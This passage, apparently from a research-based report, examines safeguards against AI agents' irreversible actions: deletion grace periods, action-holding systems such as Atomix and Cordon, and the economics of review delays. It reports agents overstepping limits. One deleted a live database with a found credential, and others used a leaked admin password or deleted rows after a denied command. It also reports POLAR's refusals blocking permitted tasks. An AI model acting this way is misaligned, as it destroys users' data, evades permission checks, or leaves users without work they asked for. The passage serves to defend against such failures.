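Cancelling a deletion was also harder than it looked. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) describes an anonymous customer who deleted a development database by mistake and tried to rescue it by attaching the volume to a service. The tool reported success and gave the volume's status as "Ready", but the files remained inaccessible and the customer lost the data. Railway explained that a volume is effectively frozen during the 48 hours and that the customer should have used the restoration link in the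 email.

A pending deletion is more dangerous when the volume is back in use. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, egartei5 had accidentally deleted a database service, created it again and reattached the old volume. The database and website were working, but Railway was still going to destroy the volume on 12 August. The customer noticed and asked Railway to cancel the deletion, and Railway replied that they had to use the link in the email. Someone who hadn't noticed would have thought the problem was fixed, then lost the live database up to two days later. Railway should at least warn customers who attach a volume that is pending deletion, and preferably cancel the deletion automatically.

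The restore link didn't always work, at least in the spring of 2026. When injung clicked it, nothing happened, but injung was able to restore the volume from the dashboard's activity feed. In *Volume restore button not working*, a customer with several deleted volumes found that the link only opened the project, and succeeded only after several tries. A company that depends on a grace period should try restoring a test volume before it needs to restore a real one.

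### What the delay would have changed for PocketOS

If the API had delayed the deletion, PocketOS would almost certainly have kept all its data. Crane knew about the accident within ten minutes, and Railway would have emailed him a restoration link. He could have cancelled the deletion that Friday afternoon, with almost 48 hours to spare and without having to reach anyone at Railway.

PocketOS would still have had an outage, because a volume pending deletion is frozen. The rental companies would have lost access to their bookings as soon as the agent sent the command. The database would have stayed down until Crane restored the volume and the service restarted, probably for less than an hour if the link worked the first time. As with a disabled encryption key, the outage would also have drawn attention to the mistake.

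The delay would not have limited the token's permissions. The token gave access to the whole account, so the agent could have deleted other volumes, changed the settings of live services or read the passwords stored there. Some of these actions can't be cancelled afterwards. For example, if an agent copies a live password into a log that other people can read, the only remedy is to change the password.

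The experiments by Kaya and colleagues suggest that agents look for such credentials. The researchers gave small open-weight models routine database tasks, some of which the models' accounts didn't have permission to complete, and left an administrator's password in one of the tables. The models used the password in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but in most trials they never came across it. Qwen3.5-9B saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them, mostly after the database had refused a command. These models are much weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, so the rates don't apply to it, but PocketOS's agent did much the same thing when its credential failed.

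Kaya and colleagues also saw agents work around a denied permission in a task about freeing disk space. The agents weren't allowed to empty or remove whole tables. After the database refused such a command, agents deleted rows from the same table instead in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. If a delay covers one destructive command but not similar ones, an agent could bypass it in the same way, even if it isn't trying to avoid the delay.

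The same study shows that a safeguard works much better when the storage system applies it to every route to deletion. Apache Cassandra, another database, by default saves a snapshot before anyone empties or removes a table. Agents destroyed protected data in 62 of 432 trials on Cassandra, and the snapshots made all of it recoverable. ClickHouse by default lets users restore a removed table for only 480 seconds, and this window doesn't cover emptied tables or deleted rows. Of the 67 ClickHouse losses that the researchers could reproduce, 17 were permanent, even though they tried to recover the data within seconds.

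Railway could build its delay the same way. In the code it published, the immediate and the delayed deletion both end with a command that destroys the volume on the machine that stores it. If that machine blocked the command until the volume had been pending for 48 hours, a forgotten API command or a missing change ID could no longer cause an immediate loss. Wiping a volume would need the same check because it also destroys the data.

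## Holding an AI agent's outside effects until its task is checked

Railway could have delayed every deletion, because it controls the disks. For an email to another company, the delay has to come before sending, in the software that passes the agent's commands to its tools. That software can hold an outgoing action until the agent has finished its task and a person or program has checked the result.

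### Acting first and undoing later

An earlier system, GoEx, carries out an agent's actions at once and then lets the user keep or undo them. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed it this way because, they argued, people often find it easier to judge what an agent has done than to judge the code it proposes to run.

GoEx undoes a call to an outside service by looking up the opposite call in a table. If the table has none, GoEx prompts a language model to write one and records whether it worked, so the first undo of each new kind is untested. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions listed there. For files, GoEx can use Git, a program that keeps earlier versions. For databases, it can leave the agent's transaction open until the user decides whether to keep the changes, which makes the undo reliable but can keep other users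 waiting.

None of this works for a sent email, because no call can reverse it. In the paper's main example, a user asks an assistant to send an important email to their boss, and it sends a sensitive email to the wrong person instead. For such cases, GoEx falls back on limiting what the agent can access. The user can let the agent read email but not send any, and GoEx gives it only the passwords for services that the user's request mentions.

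These limits would keep the assistant away from the user's bank account, but they wouldn't prevent the mistake in the example, because the user asked for an email and the assistant needs permission to send one. GoEx also treats deleting a Slack message as a way to undo sending it, although colleagues may already have read it.

### A travel booking in Atomix

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines undoing effects with holding them. The software, also called Atomix, sits between an agent and its tools. For each tool, a developer writes a short adapter that specifies what the tool changes and whether that change is reversible.

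In their example, an agent books a holiday and then emails a confirmation:

1. The agent reserves a hotel, a flight and a car. Atomix passes these requests on at once, and the agent gets real confirmations from the companies.
2. The agent calls the email tool. Atomix stores the message and replies that it is queued.
3. When the agent has no more calls in progress, the software that runs it "seals" the task. Atomix accepts no further actions for that task.
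4. If everything has succeeded, Atomix sends the email and treats the reservations as final.
5. If the flight booking has failed, Atomix discards the email and cancels the other reservations.

Cancelling the hotel may cost a fee, and the hotel has already seen the booking, whereas discarding the email costs nothing.

The "queued" reply keeps the agent from telling its user that the email has been sent. The agent can continue any work that doesn't depend on the email, and Atomix reports the final outcome when the task ends.

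Atomix treats three kinds of action differently:

| Kind of action | Examples | During the task | If the task succeeds | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel reservation, database update | Takes effect at once | It stands | Atomix reverses or cancels it |
| Bufferable | Some local file changes | Waits, with a "staged" reply | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Email, bank transfer | Waits, with a "queued" reply | Atomix releases it | Atomix discards it |

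### Two agents working on one order

A task can finish without errors and still be out of date because another agent changed something while it ran. Suppose one agent cancels a customer's order while a second changes the order's delivery address and queues an email confirming the change. If Atomix released that email as soon as the second agent finished, the customer could get a new delivery address confirmation for a cancelled order.

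Atomix gives each piece of work a number that shows its place in the sequence. It also keeps a number for each resource, such as an order, called the frontier. The rule for releasing a task T is:

```
frontier(r) ≥ e(T)   for every resource r that T has read or changed
```

Here e(T) is the highest number among the task's recorded actions. The software running the agents may raise an order's frontier to 8 only when all work on that order numbered below 8 has finished.

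Say the cancellation is number 7 and the address change is number 8. With the order's frontier at 7, the cancellation can become final but the address change has to wait. Once the cancellation is final, the frontier rises to 8. Atomix then checks whether the order has changed since the second agent read it. It has, so Atomix discards the email and has the second agent start again from the cancelled order.

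In 100 trials in which four agents worked on the same orders, Atomix allowed no conflicting changes, compared with about five per trial without coordination. Letting only one agent work at a time also prevented conflicts, but it made agents wait even when working on different orders. With Atomix, only tasks that share a resource have to wait for each other.

### The test of 500 invalid emails

Mohammadi and colleagues also tested whether emails still went out when a task failed. They ran 100 trials of each of five kinds of failure: a tool failed, a time limit passed, a final check rejected the task, the agent's information was out of date, or the agent tried several plans at once and dropped the one that included the email.

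| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| Atomix with the email labelled as reversible | 300 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 valid emails in a matching test, so none got a low score by blocking everything.

With compensation alone, the agent sends the email and tries to offset it later, which is too late in four of the five situations. Compensation did stop the emails that the final check rejected. Checkpoint replay returns the agent to an earlier saved state and runs it again. This restores the agent's memory but leaves the email in the recipient's inbox, and after a tool failure or a time limit the repeated run could send the email again.

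Try-confirm-cancel and the last method in the table also leaked nothing. The first splits each tool's action into a provisional step and a final one, and the second holds the email until the task is ready. They needed about 50 and 30 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix, but these counts are only a rough guide because the researchers wrote all the competing versions themselves. When the researchers set up try-confirm-cancel only for a database, it let out emails from abandoned plans. The results show that any method can prevent these leaks if it holds the email, and that the choice between them is mostly about convenience.

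The 300 emails that were sent because of a wrong label are the most useful warning for developers. Atomix relies on its adapters' descriptions, so if an adapter describes sending an email as reversible, Atomix sends the email immediately and cannot take it back later. Describing what a tool changes too broadly only causes extra waiting, but describing it too narrowly lets conflicting changes through.

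Atomix also doesn't check whether an email is correct. In a separate test, it released all 22 actions that had the wrong content, because the tasks had finished without technical errors. With a check for these faults added, it released none. Atomix would also release the email sent to the wrong person in GoEx's example, unless someone added a check comparing the recipient with the user's request.

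Companies can build a hold like this without Atomix. Many already use a "transactional outbox", in which a program saves an outgoing message in the same database transaction as the change it describes, and a separate program sends the message later. Mohammadi and colleagues consider this the closest equivalent in current use. Temporal, which runs Railway's 48-hour countdown, lets developers program their own hold, but it doesn't provide a general one for existing tools.

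### Checking the whole task in Cordon

Some faults are visible only when several steps are viewed together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step is reasonable by itself, but together they could send the key to everyone in the channel.

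Their software, Cordon, puts the Slack message in an outbox and makes file changes in a temporary copy, which the agent sees as if it were the real folder. Each outbox entry records:

- the destination and the content
- the earlier results that the content came from
- whether the agent has permission to send it
- a key that helps prevent duplicates after a crash
- whether Cordon has released it.

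When the agent finishes, Cordon checks the outbox and the file changes together. It can trace the Slack message back through the summary to the log with the key, even if the summary rewords the log. A filter that searches outgoing text for known passwords could miss such a message. But a harmless summary of the same log has the same origin, so Cordon will probably flag some messages that contain no secret.

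If the task passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the message. If it fails, Cordon deletes the temporary copy and cancels the message. It can also hold a single action for a person's approval.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 risky workflows, covering leaked secrets, changes to sensitive files and mass deletions. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products and research, such as prompt filters and sandboxes, stopped 14 in time, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45.

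The researchers designed the workflows around the types of risk that Cordon checks for, so its score of 45 out of 45 is weak evidence of how it would handle risks they didn't think of. A program that blocked everything would also have scored 45, but two tests with harmless tasks suggest that Cordon is more selective. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent scored 87.5% without Cordon and 90% with it. On Terminal-Bench, which uses command-line tasks, it scored 100% both times. Neither test measures how often Cordon would interrupt people in an ordinary office.

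The paper also reports that Cordon made tasks 24.6% to 27.9% faster, excluding time spent waiting for approval. With that time included, tasks took 22.7% longer than without Cordon when the reviewer approved everything (31.35 seconds instead of 25.55). They were 7.5% faster when the reviewer rejected risky actions, because the agent then stopped early. Judging from these figures, each approval took only about 12 seconds. A real reviewer in a meeting could easily take an hour, so the time saving is not a good reason to adopt Cordon.

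Deleting a temporary copy also cancelled tasks more cleanly than undoing changes to the real files. In 15 trials with deliberately failed tasks, Cordon typically cancelled in about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume its work every time. Git's ordinary restore command typically left 73 differences, because it doesn't remove new files that Git isn't tracking.

### Which actions to hold

Atomix needs to know which actions it can let through. Waghmare and Sufi propose five levels, called Reversibility Classes, with a suggested rule for each:

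| Level | Meaning | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Reading a database | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| R2 | Can be offset at a known cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Changing who has access | Ask each time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Sending a message to an outsider | Never act alone |

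They then drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use through MCP. Of these, 333 were R0. Of the other 203, they labelled 115, or 57%, irreversible. This counts tools rather than actions, and an agent may use some tools far more than others. Still, it suggests that a system that relies on undoing could not help with a large share of the tools that change something.

The labels are rough. Sufi, with AI assistance, reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher (more cautious) and 6 were lower. Sufi made most of them by approving batches that an AI had proposed, so the review can't establish which set is right. But about half the ratings changed, and the test of 500 emails showed the effect a single wrong label can have, so it makes sense to hold an action whenever its level is in doubt. The software already treats unknown tools as R4 unless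 a trusted description says otherwise.

One label per tool may not be possible. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web pages, closed the tabs and tried to get the text back. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari returned the box empty. All three lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor. Whether an agent can safely close a tab therefore depends on the browser and the page.

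An agent's reversible actions become riskier to undo as time passes. Restoring a saved file can erase a colleague's later work, and the researchers found the same problem in other systems. In one trial, an agent created a database table and a second user added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but destroyed the user's row. In another, a colleague saved a change in Git after the agent had saved one. Undoing "the last change" removed the colleague's change from the project's history instead of the agent's. A program should therefore check for later changes before it undoes anything, and leave the decision to a person if it finds any.

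Software can also refuse irreversible actions outright. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a program that looks for a series of steps that would reverse each action before the agent takes it. It scores every step from 0 to 1, and the series gets the score of its weakest step:

```
score = lowest score of any step in the series
```

If one step scores 0.95 and another 0.6, the series scores 0.6. The program blocks any action that scores below 0.8 or that has no known way to be undone.

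The refusals often prevented agents from finishing their tasks. Across six models and three kinds of customer service, average task scores improved in only 8 of 18 combinations, mostly for weaker models that handled airline bookings. For the model gpt-oss-120B, the score on retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores don't measure how much harm the refusals prevented, so refusing might still be worthwhile in some settings. But many useful tasks end with an irreversible step, such as a payment or an email, and holding that step for a check instead of refusing it still allows the agent to finish the task.

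### When the agent needs an answer

When the software queues an agent's action, the reply the agent receives contains no information from the outside world. Suppose an agent has to email a hotel to ask whether it has a wheelchair-accessible room, and then book the room. The agent can't finish the task without the hotel's answer, but the software won't send the email until the agent has finished.

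Dividing the task solves this problem. The software checks and releases the question as a small task of its own, and the agent starts another when the hotel replies. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend units of about this size, larger than a single call but smaller than a long project. The drawback is that the question is already final by the time anyone checks the booking. An agent that negotiates by email would need a check for every message, which would make holding little different from approving actions one at a time.

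Holding a nonrefundable purchase raises a similar difficulty. The agent gets no booking number for its later steps, and the fare may rise before the software releases the payment. Asking the user at the moment of buying is better for such purchases.

### Half-completed releases

A task may have several held actions, and the software can't release them all in a single all-or-nothing step. Suppose an agent has queued a payment to a supplier and an email with the order details. The payment goes through, but the supplier's mail server rejects the email. Atomix retries the email a limited number of times. If it still fails, Atomix records which action went out and which failed, and someone has to contact the supplier.

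Gray's wedding procedure, in which everyone first promises to go ahead, would prevent this. But ordinary mail servers and most web services don't support this step, so software on the agent's side can't solve the problem alone.

Releasing actions in a suitable order can reduce the damage. Atomix releases actions in the order it recorded them, so if an agent queues the email "We have paid your invoice" before the payment, the supplier could get the email even though the payment then fails. Developers should make an announcement wait until the action it announces has succeeded, whatever order the agent chose.

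As with the Gmail outbox, a crash during release can leave it unclear whether an action went out. *Nexus* (Nexilume Research, 2026) describes software that logs each operation so it can resume interrupted tasks. In a test, the log reduced duplicate writes from six per interrupted task to none. But if the software crashes after acting and before logging the action, only the receiving service can prevent a duplicate, by recognising the operation's number. Cordon doesn't resend an action that may have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. The user may then have to find out what happened, but this is usually better than repeating an action such as a payment to a supplier.

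### Disclosure and calls that bypass the hold

Holding an action prevents a disclosure only if the software recognises that the action discloses information. In Atomix's travel example, the hotel learns the guest's name and dates as soon as the agent makes the reservation. Cancelling frees the room, but the hotel still has that information. This doesn't matter for most holidays, but if a journalist is meeting a source, or a company is visiting a firm it secretly hopes to buy, the software should hold the reservation as well as the email.

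Reading can also disclose information. When an agent opens a web page, the address it requests can contain text from a private file, which the site's owner can record. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs in which attackers had misled an agent. A rule requiring approval only when the agent changed something would have caught 18 of 29 identifiable attack actions. Their own rule caught all 29. It caught the other 11 by treating a web visit as a possible leak once the agent had read data. Software can't queue these visits because the agent needs to see the page. A company can instead list the sites the agent may visit after reading private data.

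The hold also covers only the actions that pass through it, and an agent that finds a working credential, as PocketOS's did, can bypass it. Cordon blocks network access for the agent's commands by default and allows only listed addresses when a tool needs a connection. This blocks the most obvious way around the hold, but some plugins act in ways that Cordon can't observe. Cordon either blocks these plugins or records that an action has gone beyond its control. Pausing the agent is not a substitute for a hold. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that pauses in common agent frameworks do not always stop actions running in parallel.

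### Timer, check or cancellation

Software can release a held action when a timer ends or when the task passes a check. It can also drop the action if nobody approves it in time.

| Rule | If nobody looks | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on a timer | The action goes ahead | Routine messages that the user is likely to look at | Mistakes go out if the user is busy |
| Release after an automatic check | The action goes ahead if it passes | Faults that a program can recognise | Other faults pass |
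| Cancellation on timeout | The software drops the action | Payments and sensitive disclosures | Good actions lapse while the reviewer is away |

A timer by itself works worse for an agent than for a person using Gmail. Someone who clicks "Send" has normally finished the message, but an agent may queue an email in the middle of a task that later fails:

```
10:00:00  The agent queues "Your trip is booked".
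10:00:30  A 30-second timer ends, and the email goes out.
10:02:00  The flight booking fails.
```

A check at the end of the task would have discarded the email at 10:02, so the timer should start only when the task has finished. The user can then use the delay to catch what the check missed, such as a polite, correctly addressed email that they don't want to send.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that controls and records what agents do on a user's own computer. The user chooses which actions need approval. When an agent requests one, PunkGo holds it and lets the agent continue with other work. If the user has set a time limit and doesn't answer before it ends, PunkGo treats the request as rejected.

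PunkGo also deducts from an agent's limited action budget when a request fails. A rejected or expired request uses 20% of what the action itself would have used. This should discourage an agent from flooding the user with requests until one is approved, much as ICANN's 20-cent charge discouraged companies from registering names they meant to cancel. Zhang based the rate on the computing work that a request causes and hasn't tested whether it changes how agents behave.

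PunkGo checks and records actions but leaves the agent's own software to carry them out. Its hold stops an email only if that software contacts PunkGo before sending and waits for the answer. Atomix and Cordon avoid this weakness by keeping the email themselves, so it stays unsent even if the agent ignores their reply.

An approval can also go out of date. If an agent asks on Friday to pay a supplier and the user approves on Monday, the agent may have lost its permission to act in the meantime, or the supplier may have changed its bank details. PunkGo checks the agent's permissions again after the user approves, and Atomix checks whether the information behind the task has changed. A payment needs both checks, and it should match what the user approved.

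Most outgoing email should probably go through an automatic check when the task ends, followed by a short timer with a cancel button. A payment to a new recipient should wait for a person's approval and lapse if nobody answers, because a late payment is usually easier to fix than a wrong one. If the payment lapses or is cancelled, the system should notify the agent, which may otherwise tell the recipient that the money is on its way.

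## How long the delay should be

A longer delay gives people more time to notice a mistake, but it also holds up every correct action. The best length depends on how quickly people notice mistakes, how much harm those mistakes do and how much harm the waiting does.

### A simple calculation

The calculation below is an illustration, and its figures are invented. It uses these quantities:

- `p`: the chance that an action is mistaken
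- `L`: the loss if a mistaken action becomes final
- `c`: the chance that someone who notices a mistake manages to cancel it in time
- `w`: the length of the delay, in hours
- `F(w)`: the share of mistakes that someone notices within `w` hours
- `d`: the cost of delaying one action by an hour

```
net benefit = p × L × c × F(w) − d × w
```

The first part is the average loss that the delay prevents, and the second is the cost of waiting.

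The simplest assumption about detection times is that they follow an exponential curve. This means that if nobody has noticed a mistake yet, the chance that someone will notice it in the next minute is always the same, however much time has passed. With a mean detection time of `m` hours:

```
F(w) = 1 − e^(−w/m)
```

It is worth extending the delay as long as the extra time prevents more loss than it costs. The best length is the point where the two are equal:

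```
(pLc / m) × e^(−w/m) = d

w = m × ln(pLc / (d × m))
```

Suppose one action in 1,000 is mistaken, each mistake costs $10,000, and people cancel 80% of the mistakes they notice. Then `pLc` is $8, the most that any delay could save per action on average. If people take an hour on average to notice a mistake, the results are:

| | Waiting costs $0.10 an hour | Waiting costs $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
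| Best delay | 4.4 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Mistakes noticed in time | 99% | 75% |
| Average loss prevented per action | $7.90 | $6.00 |
| Cost of waiting per action | $0.44 | $2.77 |
| Net benefit per action | $7.46 | $3.23 |

No delay is worth its cost if `pLc` is at most `d × m`. In this example, this is the case when waiting costs $8 an hour or more.

### Which figures matter most

A company rarely knows how often its actions are mistaken, but a rough estimate is enough because the formula uses the logarithm of `p`. For AI agents that write software, estimates vary widely. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers later reversed 1.1% of the changes made by Claude Code, compared with 1.6% of human changes in the same projects. Another agent, OpenHands, had a reversal rate 34% higher than humans did. *Between the Commits* (2026) counted mistakes found before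 the code entered the project's history, and reported them in 15 of the 105 cases (14.3%) where Claude wrote code. Eight of the 15 were in tests rather than in the program itself.

Most of these mistakes would cost far less than $10,000, but the rates show how little the best delay depends on `p`. If waiting costs $0.10 an hour, raising `p` from 0.1% to 1.1% lengthens the best delay from 4.4 to 6.8 hours, and raising `p` to 14.3% lengthens it only to 9.3 hours.

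Detection time matters more. If waiting costs $2 an hour and an alarm halves the mean detection time to 30 minutes, the best delay falls from 1.4 hours to about one hour, and the net benefit rises from $3.23 to $4.92. So a good alarm, like the one AWS customers can set for keys pending deletion, is often a better investment than a longer delay. But alarms don't detect everything. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that 38.3% of the incidents were reported by people, such as engineers and customers, rather than by automated monitors.

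Slow detection doesn't always justify a long delay. If waiting costs $0.10 an hour, the best delay grows with the mean detection time to a maximum of about 29 hours, then shrinks. Once people need 80 hours on average to notice a mistake, no delay is worthwhile, because each hour of waiting catches too few mistakes to cover its cost.

### How quickly people notice mistakes

Hospitals have some of the best data on how long people take to notice a mistake, because their software records when a clinician orders a treatment or test and when the same clinician cancels it. In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) counted medication orders that a clinician cancelled within 30 minutes and then replaced with one at a different frequency, such as twice a day instead of once. They interviewed clinicians about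 151 of these cases soon afterwards and confirmed that 130 were mistakes.

The table compares their counts with an exponential curve that has the same total number of cancellations and the same number in the first five minutes. The curve's mean is about eight minutes.

| Time since the order | Actual cancellations | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 minutes | 6,184 | 6,184 |
| 5–10 minutes | 2,376 | 3,358 |
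| 10–15 minutes | 1,692 | 1,824 |
| 15–20 minutes | 1,316 | 990 |
| 20–25 minutes | 981 | 538 |
| 25–30 minutes | 637 | 292 |

The curve fits the first half hour fairly well, although the clinicians cancelled fewer orders than it predicts between 5 and 15 minutes, and more after that. It fits a longer period much less well. With a mean of eight minutes, it predicts that less than 3% of cancellations would come after the first half hour. But when Spector and colleagues looked at cancellations of all kinds up to 12 hours after the order, only a little more than half came within 30 minutes.

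A late cancellation may reflect a change in the patient's condition rather than a mistake. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reviews a study in which 66% of the medication orders that clinicians stopped within 45 minutes had been inappropriate, compared with 55% of all those stopped within two hours. In another study it covers, pharmacists cancelled nearly half of the mistaken orders. A delay that gives only the person who made the mistake time to catch it would miss many of these.

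Deleted social media posts are a less reliable guide. In *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy*, Minaei, Mondal and Kate (2020) asked 191 people how old their posts were when they deleted them. On average, the participants who had deleted posts reported making 24% of their deletions within two minutes and 35% after more than a week. If 24% of the remaining deletions had come in every two-minute period, almost none would have been left after an hour. The most common reason for deleting a post, given by 64% of these participants, was that it had become irrelevant. Such a post wasn't necessarily a mistake, and a delay before publication would not have prevented it.

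Records from Twitter have the same problem. *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (Torres-Lugo, Pote and colleagues, 2022) studied accounts that deleted at least ten tweets in a day. Of the accounts that did so on only one day of the month, half deleted tweets with a median age of 375 days or more, which looks more like clearing out an old account than noticing errors. *Analyzing Regrettable Communications on Twitter* (Bhattacharya, Ghosh and Ganguly, 2022) classed 14.45% of deletions as corrections of typos and similar mistakes, because the user soon posted a very similar tweet.

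Some mistakes last for years because nobody is responsible for finding them, and no practical grace period could be long enough to cover these. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) followed 762 citations of scientific papers that journals had withdrawn. Editors corrected many quickly, but the median time to correction was 1,344 days, and 278 citations remained uncorrected when the study ended.

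### Quick and slow mistakes

These records suggest that a single average is a poor basis for choosing a delay. People notice some mistakes within minutes and others only after days, and a few slow cases can greatly raise the average.

Suppose people notice 70% of mistakes after 10 minutes on average and the other 30% after three days on average. The overall mean is about 22 hours. With `pLc` at $8 and waiting at $0.10 an hour, the exponential formula gives a best delay of 28 hours. But calculating the benefit separately for the two groups gives a best delay of about one hour. People notice nearly all the quick mistakes within that hour, and they notice the slow ones too gradually to justify waiting longer. The 28-hour delay reduces the net benefit from $5.52 to $3.55 per action.

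If waiting costs only a tenth of a cent an hour, the best delay for the same mistakes is ten and a half days. This helps explain why a trash folder, which mostly takes up storage space, can keep files for weeks while an email service holds messages for seconds.

The formula also treats all losses as money that a company can average over many actions. A company that would not survive losing its only database should choose a longer delay than the formula gives.

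### When an agent takes the action

A clinician who orders the wrong dose is still looking at the patient's record and may notice the mistake there. An AI agent's user may be asleep or in a meeting, and may not know that the agent has done anything. How long a mistake takes to notice then depends mostly on when the user next checks.

Suppose a manager checks an agent's pending actions every weekday at 9:00. If the agent requests a payment at 17:05 on a Friday, a 24-hour delay ends on Saturday, before anyone has seen the request. The delay would need to last at least 64 hours to reach Monday's check. It would be simpler to count only working hours, as the UK does for suspicious payments.

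*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) gives some idea of how long people take to reject an agent's work. For changes that programming agents had proposed to make software faster, the median time to a decision was 1.2 hours for those that projects accepted and 24.3 hours for the 480 they rejected. A one-day delay would therefore have been too short for about half of the rejections.

These times are also far from exponential:

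| | Actual rejections | Exponential curve with the same median |
|---|---|---|
| Within an hour | 22% | 3% |
| After more than a week | 26% | Less than 1% |

Some of the slow rejections came from the agent Devin rather than from human reviewers. It closed 37 of its own proposals with a standard message about inactivity. Proposals also had no effect until someone accepted them, so reviewers had little reason to hurry. They might look sooner if they knew an action would go ahead without them.

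Mistakes that get past review may take much longer to appear. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that code written with AI was not much less stable at first but needed more changes over a longer period. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, found no clear increase in bug fixes within two weeks of AI-written changes, after accounting for the developers who used AI being busier in general. The two results are compatible if the extra work comes after the first two weeks, but neither study directly measured when people noticed mistakes.

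### Delays that add up

A person who sends one email waits once, but an agent may take many steps, each of which depends on the one before. If every step has to become final before the next can start, the delays add up:

| Delay for each step | Total for 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 4.4 hours | 3.7 days |
| 48 hours | 40 days |

Railway's 48-hour window is no burden for someone who deletes a volume once a year, but an agent that had to wait 48 hours after every step would be useless for most work. Even a ten-step run would take 20 days, and many agents currently work in runs that short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

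A single delay at the end of the task is much faster than a delay after every step. If each of the 20 steps has a 0.1% chance of being mistaken, the chance of at least one mistake is about 2%. With the same loss and a waiting cost of $0.10 an hour, the best single delay is 7.4 hours, compared with a total of 3.7 days for 20 separate delays. This works only if cancelling at the end still prevents the loss, which it wouldn't if the third step had already sent a customer's records to the wrong company.

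### More actions than people can read

Suppose a company's agents produce 5,000 pending actions a day, and its only reviewer can read one a minute for eight hours. The reviewer reads 480 actions, or 9.6%. The company would need 11 reviewers to read all 5,000.

A longer delay doesn't help, because another 5,000 actions arrive the next day. A shorter one may even be better. If the reviewer picks actions at random and nobody else would notice a mistake, the maximum saving from a delay falls from $8 to about $0.77 per action. With a mean detection time of one hour for the actions the reviewer reads and a waiting cost of $0.10 an hour, the best delay falls from 4.4 hours to two. If waiting costs $2 an hour, no delay saves more than it costs.

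Large companies already have this problem. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that as the number and size of code changes grew, the share that someone reviewed within 24 hours fell.

A reviewer who reads an action may still miss what is wrong with it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes made hidden mistakes. Participants often missed the hidden mistakes while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

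A better display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. If a company used such an interface to double its reviewers' workload, they could approve more actions without judging them any more accurately.

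*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors from the results alone and need to be more closely involved while the agent works. Closer involvement would help with a command like the one that deleted PocketOS's database, which gave only a volume's ID, so a reviewer who saw just the command could not have known that the volume was live. But it takes even more of the reviewer's time, so it is practical only for a small number of important tasks.

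Most of this evidence comes from experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that research on oversight is mostly theory and controlled studies with artificial checking tasks. At work, people may be more careful because their own company's money is at stake, or less careful after approving hundreds of harmless requests. The experiments are good evidence that reviewers miss mistakes, but not good evidence of how many they would miss in a particular office.

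### Ways to reduce the reading

A company can **hold fewer actions** by delaying only those whose effects are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi applied a rule of this kind to 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody was attacking the agent. The rule would have required approval for 1,904 calls, about 1.6 per run and roughly 22% of the total. If a company holds 5,000 calls of all kinds each day, a similar reduction would leave about 1,090, still more than twice what its reviewer can read. Saving a copy of files before the agent changed them removed only one more approval request. The recorded runs came from tests with a single model, so a company would need to count its own agents' actions before relying on these figures.

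Holding fewer actions also makes each review harder. The final email may look fine even if the agent took its figures from the wrong spreadsheet ten steps earlier. The reviewer has to check where the figures came from, which takes longer than a minute.

If the reviewer reads 480 of the 5,000 actions at random, more than 90% of the mistakes go out unread. A random sample is more useful for estimating how often the agents are wrong. If one action in 1,000 is a mistake, the reviewer would see about ten mistakes in 20 working days, enough for a rough estimate if the reviewer recognises them. Reading the actions with the largest possible losses first, such as payments to new recipients, can prevent more harm, but it doesn't show how often routine actions go wrong.

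Even reviewing only selected actions may not reduce the work enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test of two AI systems with nearly the same accuracy when working alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%. At those rates, 5,000 actions a day would require 1,480 to 1,960 reviews. Even then, 76% reliability would be far too low for payments.

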